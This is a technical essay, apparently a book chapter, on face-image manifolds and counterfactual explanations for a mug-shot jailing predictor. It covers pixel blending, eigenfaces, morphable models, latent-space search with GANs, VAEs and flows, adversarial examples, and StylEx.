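The true intrinsic dimension of real face images is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it directly. *PCAE* (2026), which estimates intrinsic dimension with a neural network, calls the factors behind CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, complex and unobservable. A generative model allows a partial check, because images made from a code of 20 numbers can have at most 20 intrinsic dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) used such limits to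 test its estimator. All these estimates are below the number of pixels, sometimes far below, but they are too inconsistent to support a particular number for mug shots. Measuring how curved the set of mug shots is would require comparing the linear and intrinsic dimensions of the same photographs.

### Ghosts in blended faces

Blending two photographs shows the effect of moving edges. Suppose hair has a brightness of 40 and skin 180, and one person's hairline is at row 100 and the other's at row 120. A face halfway between them should have one hairline, at row 110. The blend has dark hair above row 100, skin below row 120, and a grey band of brightness 110 in between, so it has two hairlines, each with half the normal contrast. These leftover outlines are called ghosts.

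When two face images are blended, the severity of ghosting depends on how far a feature moves relative to its size. If a pupil 12 pixels wide is 3 pixels out of place, the blend shows one pupil with a soft rim, but at 20 pixels it shows two grey pupils side by side. Turning the head shifts the nose more than the ears, so sliding one image over the other cannot line up every feature at once.

Blending a face with glasses and a face without them produces half-transparent frames, and no realistic face lies halfway between the two. Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam allow for such gaps when they describe face space as a "possibly disconnected" manifold. Beards are less of a problem, since a half-strength beard can pass for a thin one.

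The mug shots avoid the worst cases because they have a uniform pose and no glasses or hats. A blend of two would probably look like a face with a blurred mouth and eyes, surrounded by a double outline of hair and shirt. Whether this counts as "not a face" depends on how strict the standard is, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not set one.

### When adding faces works

Psychologists have long averaged photographs of faces, and the results plainly look like faces. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), Langlois and Roggman digitised portraits of students, lined up the eyes and mouths, and averaged the grey values pixel by pixel. Raters found composites of 16 or 32 faces more attractive than the individual faces were on average, which would be unlikely if they had not seen the composites as faces.

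This is weaker evidence against Ludwig and Mullainathan than it may seem. In a composite of 32 faces, each person's hairline keeps about 3% of its original contrast, so the hairlines merge into a soft blur. In a blend of two faces, each hairline keeps half its contrast, so both remain visible. Averaging many faces also smooths away blemishes, which may account for some of the composites' attractiveness. The composites do show that an average of many faces can look like a face, but a blend of two particular faces may still look poor.

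Lighting is the best case for linear methods, because light adds up. If a camera photographs a motionless face under one lamp and then under another, the sum of the two pictures is the picture it would take with both lamps on. This requires pixel values proportional to the amount of light, which ordinary image files only approximate. Blends of pictures of the same motionless face under different lighting are therefore realistic, so the set of all such pictures is convex. It is still not a subspace, because a subspace would also contain the negative of every picture, which would require lamps with negative brightness.

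The set also lies close to a low-dimensional linear subspace. Basri and Jacobs proved in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2003) that for a matte, convex object such as a chalk ball, nine fixed patterns capture at least about 98% of the reflected light under any combination of distant lamps. The mug-shot study also displayed nine eigenfaces, but this is a coincidence. Few patterns are needed because each point on a matte surface reflects light from a whole hemisphere of directions, which smooths out fine detail in the lighting. Real faces fit the theorem less exactly because skin can be shiny and a nose can cast a hard shadow across a cheek. The edge of that shadow moves with the lamp, which increases the number of components needed. The nine patterns also differ from face to face and from pose to pose.

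Turk and Pentland's recognition experiments are consistent with this. *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces* (Golland, 2005) reports that, to avoid ever naming the wrong person, the program had to answer "unknown" 19% of the time when the lighting changed, 39% when the head's orientation changed and 60% when its size changed. Changes in orientation and size, which move edges, were clearly harder for the program than changes in lighting, which leave them in place, though the uniform lighting of the training pictures may account for part of the difference.

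### Moving features instead of fading them

Linear blending can work if we describe a face partly by where its features are. In the hairline example, averaging the pixel brightness gives a grey band from row 100 to row 120, but averaging the two hairline positions gives row 110, where the hairline should be.

Active appearance models, which Cootes, Edwards and Taylor introduced in 1998, follow this plan. A person marks the same landmarks on every training photograph, such as the corners of the eyes and points along the jaw. The coordinates of the landmarks form a list s, the shape. The software then warps every photograph so that its landmarks fall in the average positions, and the brightness values of the warped picture form a second list g, the texture. To blend faces a and b, one calculates

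s = (1 − t)sₐ + t·s_b and g = (1 − t)gₐ + t·g_b,

and then warps the texture g into the shape s. The eyes move from one position to the other instead of fading out in one place and in at the next. Principal component analysis of shapes and textures gives a short list of numbers for each face, much like eigenface coordinates. The model is linear in these numbers, though the final picture is not a linear function of them, because warping moves pixels.

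In *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999), Blanz and Vetter did the same in three dimensions. They laser-scanned the heads of 200 young adults and used a form of optical flow to match each point on one head with the corresponding point on the others. They could then describe each head's shape as a list of point positions and its texture as a list of colours. Mixtures of these heads looked realistic, and adding a fixed list of numbers to a head's lists could make the face heavier or more feminine. Pose and lighting no longer had to be part of the linear model, because a graphics program could set them when drawing the head.

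Oosterhof and Todorov used a model of this kind for a task close to the one in the mug-shot study. For *The Functional Basis of Face Evaluation* (2008), they generated 300 faces with commercial software based on laser scans and asked people to rate traits such as trustworthiness and dominance. Regressing the ratings on 50 shape coordinates gave a direction for each trait, and moving a face along that direction raised or lowered people's ratings of it. When the changes were exaggerated, less trustworthy faces began to look angry, more trustworthy ones happy, and more dominant ones mature and masculine. These ratings came from people, but one could regress a neural network's score on the same coordinates.

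A linear model can produce altered faces that show what affects a judgement, provided that its coordinates describe shape and that the judgement determines the direction in which the faces are altered. For mug shots, the main drawback is that such models leave out hair and stubble. Blanz and Vetter scanned people without beards, who wore bathing caps over their hair, because nobody can say which strand on one head corresponds to which on another. Such a model could show that a predictor responds to a wide jaw, but not that it responds to an untidy beard.

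### How much of the argument holds

Ludwig and Mullainathan are right that blending two face images pixel by pixel often fails, and it fails because the set of face images is curved. But their statement is too general, since the amount of distortion depends on how the two images differ. The distortion is small when only the lighting on a motionless face changes, moderate between aligned frontal faces, and severe when features move, appear or disappear.

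Curvature is not, however, a sufficient explanation for why they found eigenfaces uninformative. Suppose that a predictor's score is the position of the white pixel in the four-pixel row:

m(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄.

This linear formula is exact for every image in the set, even though the blends of those images all fall outside it. Drawn as a picture, the weights form a strip that brightens steadily from left to right, and most people could work out that the score rises as the pixel moves right. For the sliding edge, the image's average brightness gives the edge's position just as simply.

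Components can be hard to interpret even when the set of faces is flat. The earlier faces made of one cheek pixel and one forehead pixel lie in a plane, and blending two of them gives another face of the same kind, but their second component was still misleading. Similarly, Oosterhof and Todorov's 50 coordinates describe shapes that blend well, but the directions with a clear meaning were the ones fitted to people's ratings.

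Curvature makes the components harder to interpret because it can spread one moving feature over many of them, as it did with the ripples. But the mug-shot eigenfaces would probably have been hard to interpret even without curvature, because principal component analysis ignores the score and forces its directions to be perpendicular.

Curvature matters most for the next task, changing an image to raise its score. Starting from (0, 1, 0, 0), the fastest way to raise m(x) is to add a multiple of the weights, which brightens all four pixels, the last one most. The result is no longer a picture with one white pixel. To raise the score and stay in the set, one has to move the white pixel to the right, for example to (0, 0, 1, 0). Nobody knows how to write down the equivalent rule for a face with hair, stubble and a shirt collar, so the generative approach tries to learn it from photographs.

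## From changing pixels to searching a generative model

The most direct way to make a counterfactual is to change the pixels in whatever direction raises the score fastest. This direction is the gradient ∇m(x), the list of numbers that a saliency map displays as a picture. One step of the search is

x′ = x + η∇m(x),

where η sets the size of the step. One then recalculates the gradient at x′ and takes another step, until the score is high enough. Subtracting the gradient lowers the score.

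Minimising the objective of Wachter and colleagues, λ(m(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), leads to nearly the same search. Reducing the first term moves the pixels along the gradient until the score approaches the target y′, and the second term keeps them close to the original. Any optimiser that can train the network seems to work about equally well. A search can get stuck, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

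They also noticed that DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, was already solving this problem. It looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which they call "a counterfactual by a different name". So with an ordinary pixel distance, an adversarial example is a correct solution to the objective.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear predictor scores 512 by 512 greyscale images, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel then changes by 0.001, getting brighter where its weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.00001 to the score, but there are 262,144 pixels, so the score rises by 2.6. If the score is the log-odds of jail, as in logistic regression, this raises a defendant's predicted probability of jail from 23.3%, the average jailing rate in the mug-shot study's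 validation data, to 81%.

Nobody could see the difference, since 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Saving the picture would round the change away. But a change of one full level per pixel would survive saving, still be practically invisible, and raise the score by about 10.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave this explanation in general form. If the weights of a linear score have average size w, changing each of n pixels by ε can move the score by εwn. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. However, each change must have the same sign as its pixel's weight. In the example, random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only 0.005, 512 times less, because most of the contributions cancel.

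Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They calculated the gradient once and changed every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending on the gradient's sign at that pixel. On pictures of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits easily. In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a small change of this kind.

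Ludwig and Mullainathan remark that adversarial examples are so rare in nature that they usually occur only when somebody makes them on purpose. This suggests that real mug shots are unlikely to be adversarial examples, but counterfactuals made by following the pixel gradient could be, because people use the same method to make adversarial examples.

A different pixel distance does not solve the problem. The distance that favours changing few variables worked for the law student, but in a photograph it would produce scattered specks. Growing a beard changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, so the change is very large under a distance that counts each pixel separately.

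### Searching the codes instead

A generator G turns a short list of numbers z, the code, into an image G(z). If nearly every code produces a realistic image, one can search among the codes and leave the pixels to the generator:

z′ = z + η∇m(G(z)),

where the gradient is now taken with respect to z. Decoding z′ gives the altered image, G(z′).

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) set out the full procedure in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. The search starts from a code that reproduces the original photograph, which is easier to find with some kinds of generator than with others. It then changes the code in steps until the predictor's confidence in the target class passes a chosen threshold, and returns the decoded image. If the confidence hasn't passed the threshold after a fixed number of steps, the search stops without a result. For a predictor with a continuous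 score, the search continues until the score reaches a chosen value. The predictor and the generator can be trained separately, so one generator of faces can help to explain many predictors.

An example with two pixels shows the difference between the searches. Suppose the real images are exactly the points (cos θ, sin θ), which form a circle of radius 1. Photographs cannot have negative brightness, but this does not affect the example. The generator takes the angle θ as its code and returns the corresponding point. The predictor's score m is the second coordinate.

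We start from the image (1, 0), whose code is θ = 0 and whose score is 0. The pixel gradient is (0, 1), so a pixel step with η = 1 leads to (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and is not a real image. A second step leads to (1, 2), and further steps raise the score without limit while moving the point further from the circle. Smaller steps follow the same straight line.

In latent space, the score is sin θ, whose slope at θ = 0 is 1. A step with η = 1 therefore leads to θ = 1 radian, which decodes to (0.54, 0.84), a point on the circle. The slope there is 0.54, so the next step is shorter and ends at about (0.03, 1.00). The search then converges to (0, 1), the real image with the highest score.

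The same generator also fixes blending. Averaging the pixels of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the circle, like the blended face with two faint hairlines. Averaging their codes, 0 and 90 degrees, gives 45 degrees, which decodes to (0.71, 0.71), on the circle.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran a similar test with points on a helix in three-dimensional space. They trained a classifier to tell the upper half from the lower half, trained a generator on the points, and compared 1,000 searches of each kind that reached the required confidence. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches in the original space and 0.01 for searches in latent space. They could measure these distances exactly because the helix has a formula, which nobody can do for faces.

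### What the generator removes from the gradient

The chain rule shows how the two searches are related. Let J be the Jacobian of the generator, a table with one row for each pixel and one column for each number in the code. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes as that number changes. With x = G(z), the chain rule gives

∇m(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇m(x).

A small change in the code changes the image by J times that change. One latent step therefore changes the image to approximately

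G(z′) ≈ x + ηJJᵀ∇m(x).

The pixel search stepped to x + η∇m(x), so the only new factor is JJᵀ. Each column of J is a small change that the generator can make to the image, such as a slightly thicker beard. Together, the columns span the directions along the image manifold. Multiplying by Jᵀ takes the dot product of the pixel gradient with each column, which removes the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to all of them and so points straight off the manifold.

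On the circle, the Jacobian at angle θ is the column (−sin θ, cos θ). At 45 degrees, the image is (0.71, 0.71) and the pixel gradient is (0, 1), which is the sum of (−0.5, 0.5), pointing along the circle, and (0.5, 0.5), pointing outwards. Multiplying the gradient by JJᵀ keeps the first part and removes the second. At the starting point (1, 0), the gradient already pointed along the circle, so there was nothing to remove. The pixel step still left the circle because the step was straight and the circle curves. A latent step stays on the circle because the decoder maps every code to a point on it.

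A second predictor on the circle shows what this does to adversarial examples. Let its score be

x₂ + 100(‖x‖ − 1),

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The extra term is zero at every point of the circle, so this predictor gives every real image the same score as m does, and no test on real images could tell them apart. But moving from (1, 0) to (1.01, 0) raises the new score by 1, as much as moving all the way to the top of the circle. The pixel gradient at (1, 0) is now (100, 1), and a pixel search shoots outwards. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the 100, and the latent step again lands at (0.54, 0.84).

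According to Dombrowski and colleagues, ordinary predictors behave similarly because they are trained only on real images, which leaves their slope in directions off the manifold poorly specified. If the manifold had 100 dimensions, a random direction in a 262,144-dimensional pixel space would have on average 0.04% of its squared length along the manifold.

Latent search gives the same counterfactuals for both predictors on the circle, so it cannot reveal that one of them is easy to fool. This vulnerability would matter to someone checking a security system, but it matters less to Ludwig and Mullainathan, who want to know which features of real faces are associated with jailing.

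The cancellation is exact only when the generator's images lie on the manifold. Some generators are invertible and use as many code numbers as there are pixels, so their Jacobians leave no direction out completely. For these generators, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the off-manifold part of the step shrinks to zero as the layer of data around the manifold gets thinner, provided the generator closely matches the data distribution. Their theorem for generators with shorter codes needs the stronger assumption that the generator can produce every image on the manifold.

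### What the method assumes

Ludwig and Mullainathan state that their generator must be able to depict the features that matter and that faces with nearby codes must look alike.

If a generator had learned only the part of the circle between −45 and 45 degrees, the search would stop at (0.71, 0.71), with a score of 0.71. The result would not show that real images with higher scores exist. With faces, the failure could be harder to notice, because a generator that never produces beards can still raise the score by changing something else, and the resulting pair of faces would look like a complete answer.

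Without the second requirement, a small step in the code could change the face in many ways unrelated to the score. Even with a smooth generator, a step can overshoot if the codes are badly spaced. Suppose another generator for the circle maps a code φ to (cos 3φ, sin 3φ). It produces the same images, but its slope at (1, 0) is 3, so a step with η = 1 leads to φ = 3, an angle of 9 radians. The decoded image is (−0.91, 0.41), on the far side of the circle.

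A smaller η would correct this case, but not one in which the generator stretches some features more than others. JJᵀ contains the Jacobian twice, so the effect of stretching is squared. If a face generator changes grooming three times as fast as face width for the same change in the code, a small gradient step in the code changes grooming nine times as much, even when the predictor is equally sensitive to both. People comparing the two faces would probably name grooming and miss the change in width.

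Pegios and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, correct for the stretching by measuring distance between codes through the images they produce. Apart from a rescaling of the step length, the basic version of their update is

z′ = z + η(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇m(x).

To a first approximation, the image now changes by the part of the pixel gradient that lies along the manifold, however the generator spaces its codes. For the badly spaced circle, dividing by JᵀJ = 9 shrinks the step from 3 to 1/3, and the image again lands at (0.54, 0.84). The full method also uses the generator's uncertainty to penalize crossing regions with little data. Ordinary latent steps can stray into such regions, as Pegios and colleagues found with an artificial data set with a hole in it.

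This correction relies on pixel distance, which matches human perception poorly. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that, because of this mismatch, a powerful generator can produce adversarial examples that lie on the manifold. These images are realistic, but their scores have changed for reasons people can't recognise. Zaher and colleagues instead measure distance using the internal features of a vision network trained to resist adversarial examples.

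Their search begins with two images, the original and a real example of the target class. It finds a short path between their codes, then gradually moves the far end back towards the original while keeping the predictor's answer fixed. On three image data sets, this did better than the earlier latent searches they compared it with. The search also uses a third network, and it seems that a feature this network ignores could be changed without penalty.

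Dell and Rambachan still list as an open problem how to move data along a score without leaving the manifold. Most of the obstacles they describe concern text, where they know of no clear example of the method working with a trained outcome predictor.

### Judging a counterfactual

A good counterfactual changes the prediction, stays close to the original and looks realistic. Researchers measure these properties separately, and a method can score very well on one or two of them without producing useful counterfactuals.

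The usual measure for the first is the flip rate, the share of attempts in which the predictor's decision changes to the requested one. When Dombrowski and colleagues ran an earlier method, which tries random changes to the code, it succeeded in 438 of 500 attempts, a flip rate of 87.6%. If the predictor gives a continuous score, such as the probability of jail, and no threshold is set, one can report the average change in the score instead. Adversarial examples have very high flip rates, so a high flip rate does not show that the change means anything to a person.

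The simplest measure of closeness is the distance between the two images in pixel space, but one can instead compare their latent codes, or the features that a vision network extracts from them. The choice of measure can reverse which of two altered images is closer to the original. In tests on celebrity portraits, Dombrowski and colleagues found that adversarial examples were very close to their originals in pixel space, but in latent space they were further from the originals than the counterfactuals were.

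Realism is harder to measure because nobody can calculate how far a picture is from the set of real faces. The most common measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares whole sets of images. One runs the real and the generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal features, usually 2,048 numbers per image. The distance is then

‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2)),

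where μ is the mean of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones had 0.5 for both, the distance would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

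One distorted face among thousands barely affects this number, so a low value doesn't guarantee that any particular counterfactual is realistic. A set of unaltered photographs compared with itself scores a perfect zero, so a method can also score well by changing almost nothing. A method that changes nothing has a flip rate of zero, but one that adds faint adversarial noise can do well on both measures.

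A separately trained classifier can check for such noise. Dombrowski and colleagues used a network that counts pedestrians in video frames from a shopping mall. Pixel search made it count people in empty places and miss people who were plainly there, while a second network counted correctly in the same images. The two networks gave similar counts for the images made by latent search, which is good evidence that the generator had added or removed something that looked like people. This check is less suitable for finding a predictor's quirks, because a faithful picture of a quirk may have no effect on a second network that doesn't share it.

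Other automatic measures also have flaws. IM2, for example, divides by the total brightness of the image, so brighter pictures tend to get better scores. Dombrowski and colleagues consider a large study with human judges the most reliable test, but such studies are expensive, and the few they cite had between 9 and 60 participants. For a property that people can see, such as age, researchers can check whether the altered face shows it, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did before they studied jailing.

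The criteria also conflict. On the circle, the closest point to (1, 0) with a score of 0.84 is (1, 0.84), at a distance of 0.84, but it is not a real image. The closest real image with that score is (0.54, 0.84), at a distance of 0.96. REVISE, a method that Joshi and colleagues published in 2019, makes the trade-off adjustable by applying the objective of Wachter and colleagues to codes:

λ · (prediction error of G(z)) + d(x, G(z)).

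When Dombrowski and colleagues gave the distance more weight, the altered portraits stayed closer to the originals but changed a separately trained classifier's answer less often. They prefer to leave the distance term out and rely on the search stopping soon after it reaches the target. This is simpler and faster, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is the closest realistic image with the required score.

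### Predictors with readable gradients

A pixel search can work without a generator for some predictors. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network more resistant to adversarial examples by including them, correctly labelled, in its training. The digit network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

With ordinary networks, a pixel search for a target class usually gives a grainy version of the original image. Santurkar and colleagues discovered that the same search on adversarially trained networks gives images that strikingly resemble the target class, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier resistant by averaging its answers over many noisy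 copies of the input. The effect therefore isn't specific to adversarial training.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They split random noise into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it, and call a model robust off the manifold if the second part has little effect on its output. They prove that, for very small noise, this robustness is equivalent to the pixel gradient lying almost entirely along the manifold.

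The circle shows why if we add a third predictor, x₂/‖x‖, which agrees with m at every point of the circle but does not change when a point moves straight outwards. At (0.71, 0.71), its pixel gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), which is exactly the part of m's gradient that JJᵀ kept. The part that JJᵀ removed, which pointed off the circle, made up half the squared length of m's gradient. The new predictor's pixel gradient is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so a pixel search with steps of 0.1 drifts only about 5% outside the circle on its way from (1, 0) to the top. A large step would still leave the circle, because the step is straight and the circle curves.

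The reason resistance training has this effect is less obvious, since it penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network must also classify real images correctly, so it has to stay sensitive to the differences between classes but can lose its other sensitivity. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier are zero in parts of the image that carry no information about the class, such as a background that is equally common behind cats and dogs.

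Augustin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used such a classifier to make counterfactuals directly in pixel space. They limited the total change to the image and searched within that limit for the version with the highest confidence in the target class. The search produced recognisable changes with the resistant classifier but not with an ordinary one. They chose this approach because they wanted the classifier to learn which changes are meaningful, rather than have a generator impose them.

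The main drawback is the need to train a new predictor. If a hospital wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a scan, counterfactuals from a more resistant classifier explain a different model. This would matter less for the mug shots, because the aim is to understand the judges, and any network that predicts their decisions well could replace the original. But Srinivas and colleagues found that too much robustness harms both accuracy and the readability of the gradients. The mug-shot predictor explains only about 3% of the variation in judges' decisions, so it has little accuracy to lose.

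## Counterfactuals from GANs, autoencoders and invertible networks

A search over latent codes that aims to explain a real photograph's score must start from a code that reproduces the photograph. Generative adversarial networks make sharp images but don't provide this code. Autoencoders provide an approximate one, and normalizing flows provide an exact one but require a lot of memory.

### Two networks in competition

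A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, over real photographs x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. The discriminator's weights change to raise the total, and the generator's weights change to lower it. If the discriminator gives real photographs 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the total is −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, the total falls to −1.39. At that point the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

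This procedure never assigns a code to a real photograph, so one has to look for a code afterwards, which researchers call GAN inversion. In the version that Dombrowski and colleagues describe, one searches for the z that minimises

‖h(G(z)) − h(x)‖,

where h returns the internal features of another network, such as Inception. The search can get stuck, and it ignores any difference that h does not register. Even a perfectly trained GAN may have several codes for one photograph. When Dombrowski and colleagues inverted celebrity portraits, the decoded images differed slightly from the originals, most visibly where an arm was in the picture or the background was elaborate.

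Comparing the counterfactual G(z′) with the reconstruction G(z) is therefore safer than comparing it with the photograph. If a mug shot scores 0.23 and its reconstruction scores 0.30, reconstruction has changed the score by 0.07 before the search begins. Reconstruction also causes some of the visible differences between the photograph and the counterfactual.

### Codes from an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder e and a generator G that are trained together. The encoder turns a photograph into a short code, the generator turns the code back into an image, and training minimises the reconstruction error ‖G(e(x)) − x‖². The trained encoder computes a code for any photograph in one pass. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the encoder is an exact inverse of the generator only if training is perfect and the code's length equals the dimension of the image manifold, which is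 unknown for faces.

An ordinary autoencoder can leave gaps between its codes, and a code in a gap may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, reduces this problem by having the encoder return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The generator receives a random draw from this range, so neighbouring codes have to decode to similar images. A penalty,

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

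pulls each range towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which packs the codes together.

VAE images tend to be blurry because they average over details that the code leaves open. If a short code leaves the moving hairline equally likely to be at row 100 or 120, the image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which has the same grey band as a pixel blend of two faces. On handwritten digits, Dombrowski and colleagues got sharper images from a GAN than from a VAE, although the GAN also produced stray pixels.

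### Generators that run backwards

A normalizing flow is a generator built from many steps that each have an exact inverse. A typical step splits a list of numbers into two halves, leaves the first half alone, and uses it to calculate how to scale and shift the second. For example, if the list is (2, 3) and the 2 leads to a scale of 4 and a shift of 1, the result is (2, 13). To undo the step, we recalculate the scale and shift from the unchanged 2 and get (13 − 1)/4 = 3. A complicated neural network can calculate the scale and shift, because that calculation never has to be inverted.

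Invertibility also lets one calculate the probability density that the flow assigns to a photograph:

q(x) = q_Z(z) · |det ∂z/∂x|, with z = G⁻¹(x).

Here q_Z is the density of the codes, usually a normal distribution, and the determinant corrects for stretching. In one dimension, the density falls to a third wherever the flow stretches the codes threefold. Training raises the average of log q(x) over the real photographs. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of generative models, flows are easier to train to convergence than GANs and VAEs but less expressive because every step must be invertible.

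The code and every layer of the flow must hold as many numbers as the image. For portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore switched to StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. They shrank each generated portrait to 64 by 64 before passing it to their classifier. The classifier could not respond to details lost in the shrinking, so any such details in the counterfactuals came from the generator alone.

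Dombrowski and colleagues proved that latent steps stay close to the manifold, even though the flow's code has as many dimensions as the image. If the flow matches the data closely, nearly all its images must fall inside the thin layer of data around the manifold. But the codes are spread equally in every direction, so the flow has to shrink some directions to the thickness of the layer. A latent step applies this shrinking twice, so if the flow shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, the step keeps only a ten-thousandth of the pixel gradient in that direction.

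This result holds for small steps and a flow that fits the data well, but it is hard to confirm that the fit is good enough. The training loss differs from the mismatch between the flow and the data by a constant that is unknown for photographs, so a low loss does not show that the mismatch is small.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of familiar subjects. One recognised digits with 99% accuracy, and another recognised blond hair with 94%. They searched until the classifier was 99% confident of the new class. To turn a 4 into a 9, the search closed the gap at the top without changing the digit's slant or stroke width. In the portraits, it changed mainly the hair. They did not report the Fréchet inception distance, because a search that stays among a generator's images would score about the same as the generator.

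Researchers still use flows for explanation. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow to find counterfactuals that remain valid across a group of different predictors.

### Training a generator to hit a score

One can train the generator to produce counterfactuals directly, without a new search for each photograph. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020) built a GAN that receives a photograph's code and a requested score. They divided the range of scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins, so with ten bins a user might ask for a version of the face that scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Going through the bins in order produces a series of faces in which the relevant features become steadily stronger.

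Three requirements shape the training. The discriminator has to find the altered faces realistic, and the predictor has to give them the requested scores. The generator also has to preserve the original photograph, which it does by keeping two errors small. In the notation of *DISSECT* (2021), a later method that used this one as a baseline, with m for the predictor and c for the requested score, they are

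‖x − G(x, m(x))‖₁ and ‖x − G(G(x, c), m(x))‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The left-hand error is small if asking for the photograph's own score returns the photograph. The right-hand one is small if altering the face and then asking for the old score brings the original back, which discourages the generator from dropping a mole or an earring on the way. The price is that every new predictor needs a newly trained generator.

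Singla and colleagues tested whether the method could expose a known bias. They trained one smile classifier on celebrity portraits in which all the smiling faces were male, and another on portraits without this imbalance. Faithful counterfactuals for the biased classifier should often change a person's apparent sex along with the smile, so they used a separate network to detect such changes. Counterfactuals meant to add a smile changed the apparent sex in 12% of cases for the biased classifier and 7% for the unbiased one. Those meant to remove a smile changed it in 35% and 8% of cases, respectively.

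The method therefore pointed to the right bias but probably understated it greatly. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, repeated the experiment and measured the biased classifier's actual bias, which implied that the sex should have changed in 75% and 67% of cases. Their own method, DiVE, changed it in only 22% and 36%. They also note that the generator in progressive exaggeration learns from the same images as the classifier. If those images are biased, the generator can itself learn that smiling faces are male, so some of the changes of sex may reflect the generator's training instead of the classifier's. DiVE's generator did not train on the biased images.

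### One feature at a time

A counterfactual that changes the eyes, mouth and hair together does not show how much each contributes to the score. Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, addressed this with StylEx, a system based on the generator StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 converts its random code into an intermediate code, w, and then into many style coordinates that control the layers drawing the image. Earlier work had found that a single style coordinate often controls one visible property.

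A generator trained without the classifier may fail to reproduce the features the classifier responds to. StylEx therefore uses the classifier while training an encoder and a generator together as an autoencoder. The encoder maps the photograph x to a vector w. StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x) to w and computes the style coordinates from the result, which the generator uses to produce a reconstruction x′. Besides the usual GAN and reconstruction terms, the training loss includes the difference between C(x′) and C(x), which penalizes reconstructions that look right but have lost a feature the classifier uses.

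After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that matter:

1. For many images outside the target class, it raises and lowers each coordinate in turn and records how much the classifier's score for the target class changes.
2. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, ignoring any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
3. It sets aside the images for which this one change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

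Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to seven classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. For six of them, they measured how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision on 1,000 random images. They also ran AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
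| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

For the retinal images, the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes, so no change to its codes could show the disease. For faces, training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference. A separately trained generator may therefore be enough to explain a face predictor, but age and gender are among the most conspicuous properties of a face. If a predictor relied on slight skin blemishes, an ordinary generator might fail to reproduce them, as it did with the retinal disease. Ten coordinates were too few to capture the many differences between cats and dogs, but using 40 raised the success rate to 94%.

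People could also tell the StylEx features apart. After seeing two animations of one feature, they picked out another animation of the same feature 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. They did so 65% to 91% of the time with coordinates chosen by an earlier method. When Lang and colleagues asked another group to describe each change in one to four words, everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the perceived-age classifier.

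### Several explanations at once

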